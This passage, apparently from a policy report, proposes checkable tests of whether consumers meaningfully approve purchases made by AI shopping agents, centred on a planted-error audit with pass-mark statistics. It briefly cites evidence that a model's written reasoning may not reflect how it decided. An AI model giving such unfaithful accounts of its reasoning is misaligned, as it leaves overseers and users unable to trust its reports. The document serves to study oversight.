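**Frequency.** Perplexity and Anthropic have warned American standards officials about approval fatigue, according to Bengio and colleagues. Nobody has established how many prompts are too many for shoppers. A limit of thirty a month, or about one a day, is a guess.

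Providers could stay under the cap by merging unrelated purchases into huge bundles or by encouraging users to switch approval off. They should therefore publish the average number of items per prompt and the share of users who have switched approval off. That share can include users who still supervise the agent. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A provider could also meet the cap by not asking when it should, so the rule for when to ask has to be set separately.

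A checkable standard would require that users can withdraw their consent. To test this, a tester subscribes to something through the agent, cancels it and checks the card for further charges over three months. This would catch a provider that ends the agent's own permission but leaves the seller's subscription running. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they tried let users change permissions later, so the requirement would not be unusual. Busch suggests a "withdrawal API" for purchases that consumers have a legal right to withdraw from, which would let an agent do what the consumer can do with a button.

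To check the record, the tester gives it to someone who knows nothing about the purchase. Within five minutes, that person should be able to find the user's instruction, the screen as the user saw it, what the agent bought and any later charges. Without this test, a provider could hand over thousands of lines of log data and claim to be transparent. *Anumati* argues for records in which agents explain how they evaluated each clause of a policy. These explanations could help an investigator, but a copy of the screen is more dependable, because Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision.

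### How to plant an error

The planted-error test is the only one of the eight that measures whether approval works as a check on the agent. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. For a shopping agent, the test could work like this:

1. Users join a panel and agree that some of their bundles over the next year will contain a deliberate error. They don't know when.
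2. The auditor picks about one bundle in 200 at random and changes one thing so that it breaks the user's instruction. A refundable hotel might become non-refundable.
3. The screen displays the changed term exactly as it would display a real one.
4. If the user taps to approve, the software stops before any seller or bank receives anything. The user answers a short question about the changed term, learns that it was a test and gets the correct bundle back.

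No money moves and no hotel holds a room for a fake booking. If the price rises in the meantime, the provider should honour the original one. The auditor should exclude urgent purchases, such as medicine or a flight that evening.

People miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so a test with too many errors would make users look more vigilant than they are. The auditor should match the test's error rate to the agent's real one as closely as possible. One in 200 is a placeholder until someone measures the real rate.

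The auditor should count an error as noticed if the user removes the altered item, changes it or names the problem. Refusing the trip because the hotel looks ugly doesn't count as noticing that the room is non-refundable. Some users will see that it is non-refundable and book it anyway, which is an acceptable decision. The question in step 4 separates them from people who didn't see it. The auditor has to ask it before the user learns about the test, because few people will admit afterwards that they weren't looking.

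The auditor should also count false refusals in a random sample of unaltered bundles, because a user who rejects every bundle will catch every error. A refusal is false only if the user wrongly believed that something was wrong with the bundle, so it doesn't count if the user simply decided not to go to Lisbon.

If the first 14 users who receive a planted error all notice it, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of noticing is above 80%. If the rate were only 80%, 14 users in a row would notice about 4.4% of the time (0.8^14). Thirteen in a row would not be enough, because that would happen 5.5% of the time.

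A test with 14 trials is easy to run but strict, because a single miss means failure. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a good screen, on which 90% of users notice errors, would pass.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% screen passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |

An auditor should fix the number of trials in advance, and 100 is a sensible minimum for a decision with consequences. Otherwise a provider could repeat the 14-trial version until it passed by chance. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so in practice each one needs a different person. Fourteen catches by one careful accountant would not show how well other users would do.

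The auditor should report different kinds of error separately, because an average could hide the fact that users missed one kind entirely. Wrong dates are probably easy to spot. Errors that depend on a chain of earlier steps are harder, and even Hossain and colleagues' best screen didn't help people spot them.

An auditor could also include a few of the deliberately false summaries that Hossain and colleagues want researchers to try, but users' results on these shouldn't count towards the pass mark. Users can't fairly be expected to catch a false statement on the only screen they have, and the provider is at fault for making it.

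**No screen has yet passed.** With Hossain and colleagues' best screen, volunteers caught 75.8% of the bad requests and refused 14.2% of the good ones. It would miss both pass marks, even though bad requests were far more common in the test than they would be in real use. A screen that labels departures from the instruction might do better. If no design gets people to catch more than 80% of bad requests, the pass mark may be too strict, or people may be unable to supervise an agent reliably this way. In the latter case, providers should rely more on limits set in advance.

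A very good agent could fail for the same reason. Suppose one agent makes errors in 10% of bundles and its users catch 90% of them, while another makes errors in 1% and its users catch half. The first leaves its users with ten bad purchases per 1,000 bundles and the second with five. Most people should prefer the second agent, even though it fails the test. Its provider could fairly advertise the agent's accuracy, but could not fairly claim that customer approval is a safeguard.

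Planting an error directly requires the provider's cooperation. A consumer organisation without that cooperation could set up a small online shop that adds a clearly stated monthly charge to its products, recruit volunteers to buy from it through their own agents, and refund them. This would test the agent and the user together, since the agent might decline the charge before the user saw it.

### Scoring the Lisbon screen

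The table scores the original prompt, "Lisbon trip, €1,168. Confirm", and the rewritten screen with a switch for each item.

| Test | Original prompt | Rewritten screen |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Pass: the user saw €1,168 and paid €1,168 | Needs test purchases |
| Disclosure | Fail: no refund terms, no later charges, no mention of unrequested extras | Pass |
| Removal | Fail: one button for five contracts | Pass |
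| Refusal | Fail: refusing the lounge means losing the trip | Pass: "Not now" takes one tap |
| Recall | Fail: nobody could state the later charges | Needs users |
| Planted errors | Fail: a non-refundable room looks the same as a refundable one | Needs users |
| Frequency | Unknown from one purchase | Unknown from one purchase |
| Withdrawal and record | Fail: no way shown to cancel the lounge | Offers cancellation in the app; record unknown |

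The original prompt passes one test, but only because it makes so few claims. It fails the tests of recall and planted errors, and no panel is needed to show this, because the information people would have to remember or check is missing. The rewritten screen does well on everything a checker can judge by inspection, but it is still unknown whether people would read it.

### Cost, friction and other objections

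A patient shopper with a credit card can run most of the tests, but the planted-error test needs many more transactions. If one bundle in 200 contains a planted error, 100 trials require 20,000 bundles. A large provider could reach that number quickly. If 1% of Muse's roughly 10 million users joined a panel and each approved one bundle a month, the auditor would have 100 trials in about six days. A start-up whose panel approved 500 bundles a month would need more than three years.

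Small providers could reasonably start with the tests that need no panel, in line with ELI's principle of scaling duties to size. They could also share an approval screen, such as the one in a payment wallet, and pool their results. ELI is working with the UN's trade-law commission on model contract terms, due by March 2027 and meant as a benchmark for industry and consumer bodies. Terms like these could specify a shared test so that each company need not invent its own.

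Critics could fairly say that a consent standard will produce more screens and more reading. The UK authority says that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could stunt growth, and few shoppers would welcome a longer checkout. But a provider can't pass these tests just by adding obstacles, because the frequency cap limits prompts and the planted-error test counts false refusals. The testing also takes little time. If a user spends two minutes on one trial every 200 bundles, the average is 0.6 seconds per bundle.

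The pass marks would still prevent some sales, including sales of things people would have enjoyed. Losing those sales isn't justified for small, returnable purchases, which agents usually shouldn't ask users about anyway.

A screen can pass overall and still work badly for some groups of users. Suppose 76 of 80 younger users notice a planted error but only 11 of 20 older users do. The total is 87 out of 100, which is just enough to pass, although nearly half of the older users missed the error. Auditors should therefore report results separately by age and for people who use screen readers or shop in a second language, with enough trials in each group to give reliable results.

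People also want different amounts of control. A user who says "book anything, I don't care" has given the agent more discretion, so fewer facts are material and fewer changes would count as errors. The tests allow for this because they measure each purchase against that user's own instruction, which a provider can't supply by making "I don't care" the default setting for everyone.

Any provider that has to pass a test will design for it, and much of that would be welcome. If a company moves the refund terms to the top of the screen because auditors look for them, the terms are still easier for users to find.

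A provider might make its product behave differently when an auditor is watching, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions tests. It might show panel members clearer screens, remind them to check their bookings, or plant errors too obvious to miss. The auditor should therefore choose the errors, from real complaints where possible, and hide the panel members' identities from the team that designs the screen. Testers with ordinary accounts can then compare their screens with the panel's.

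Panel members may also be more careful than other customers because they expect planted errors. That would make the results too favourable, so auditors should check whether panel members report more of the agent's real mistakes than other customers do. If they do, the provider could offer planted errors to everyone. An occasional harmless error might keep people attentive, though some customers would understandably hate it.
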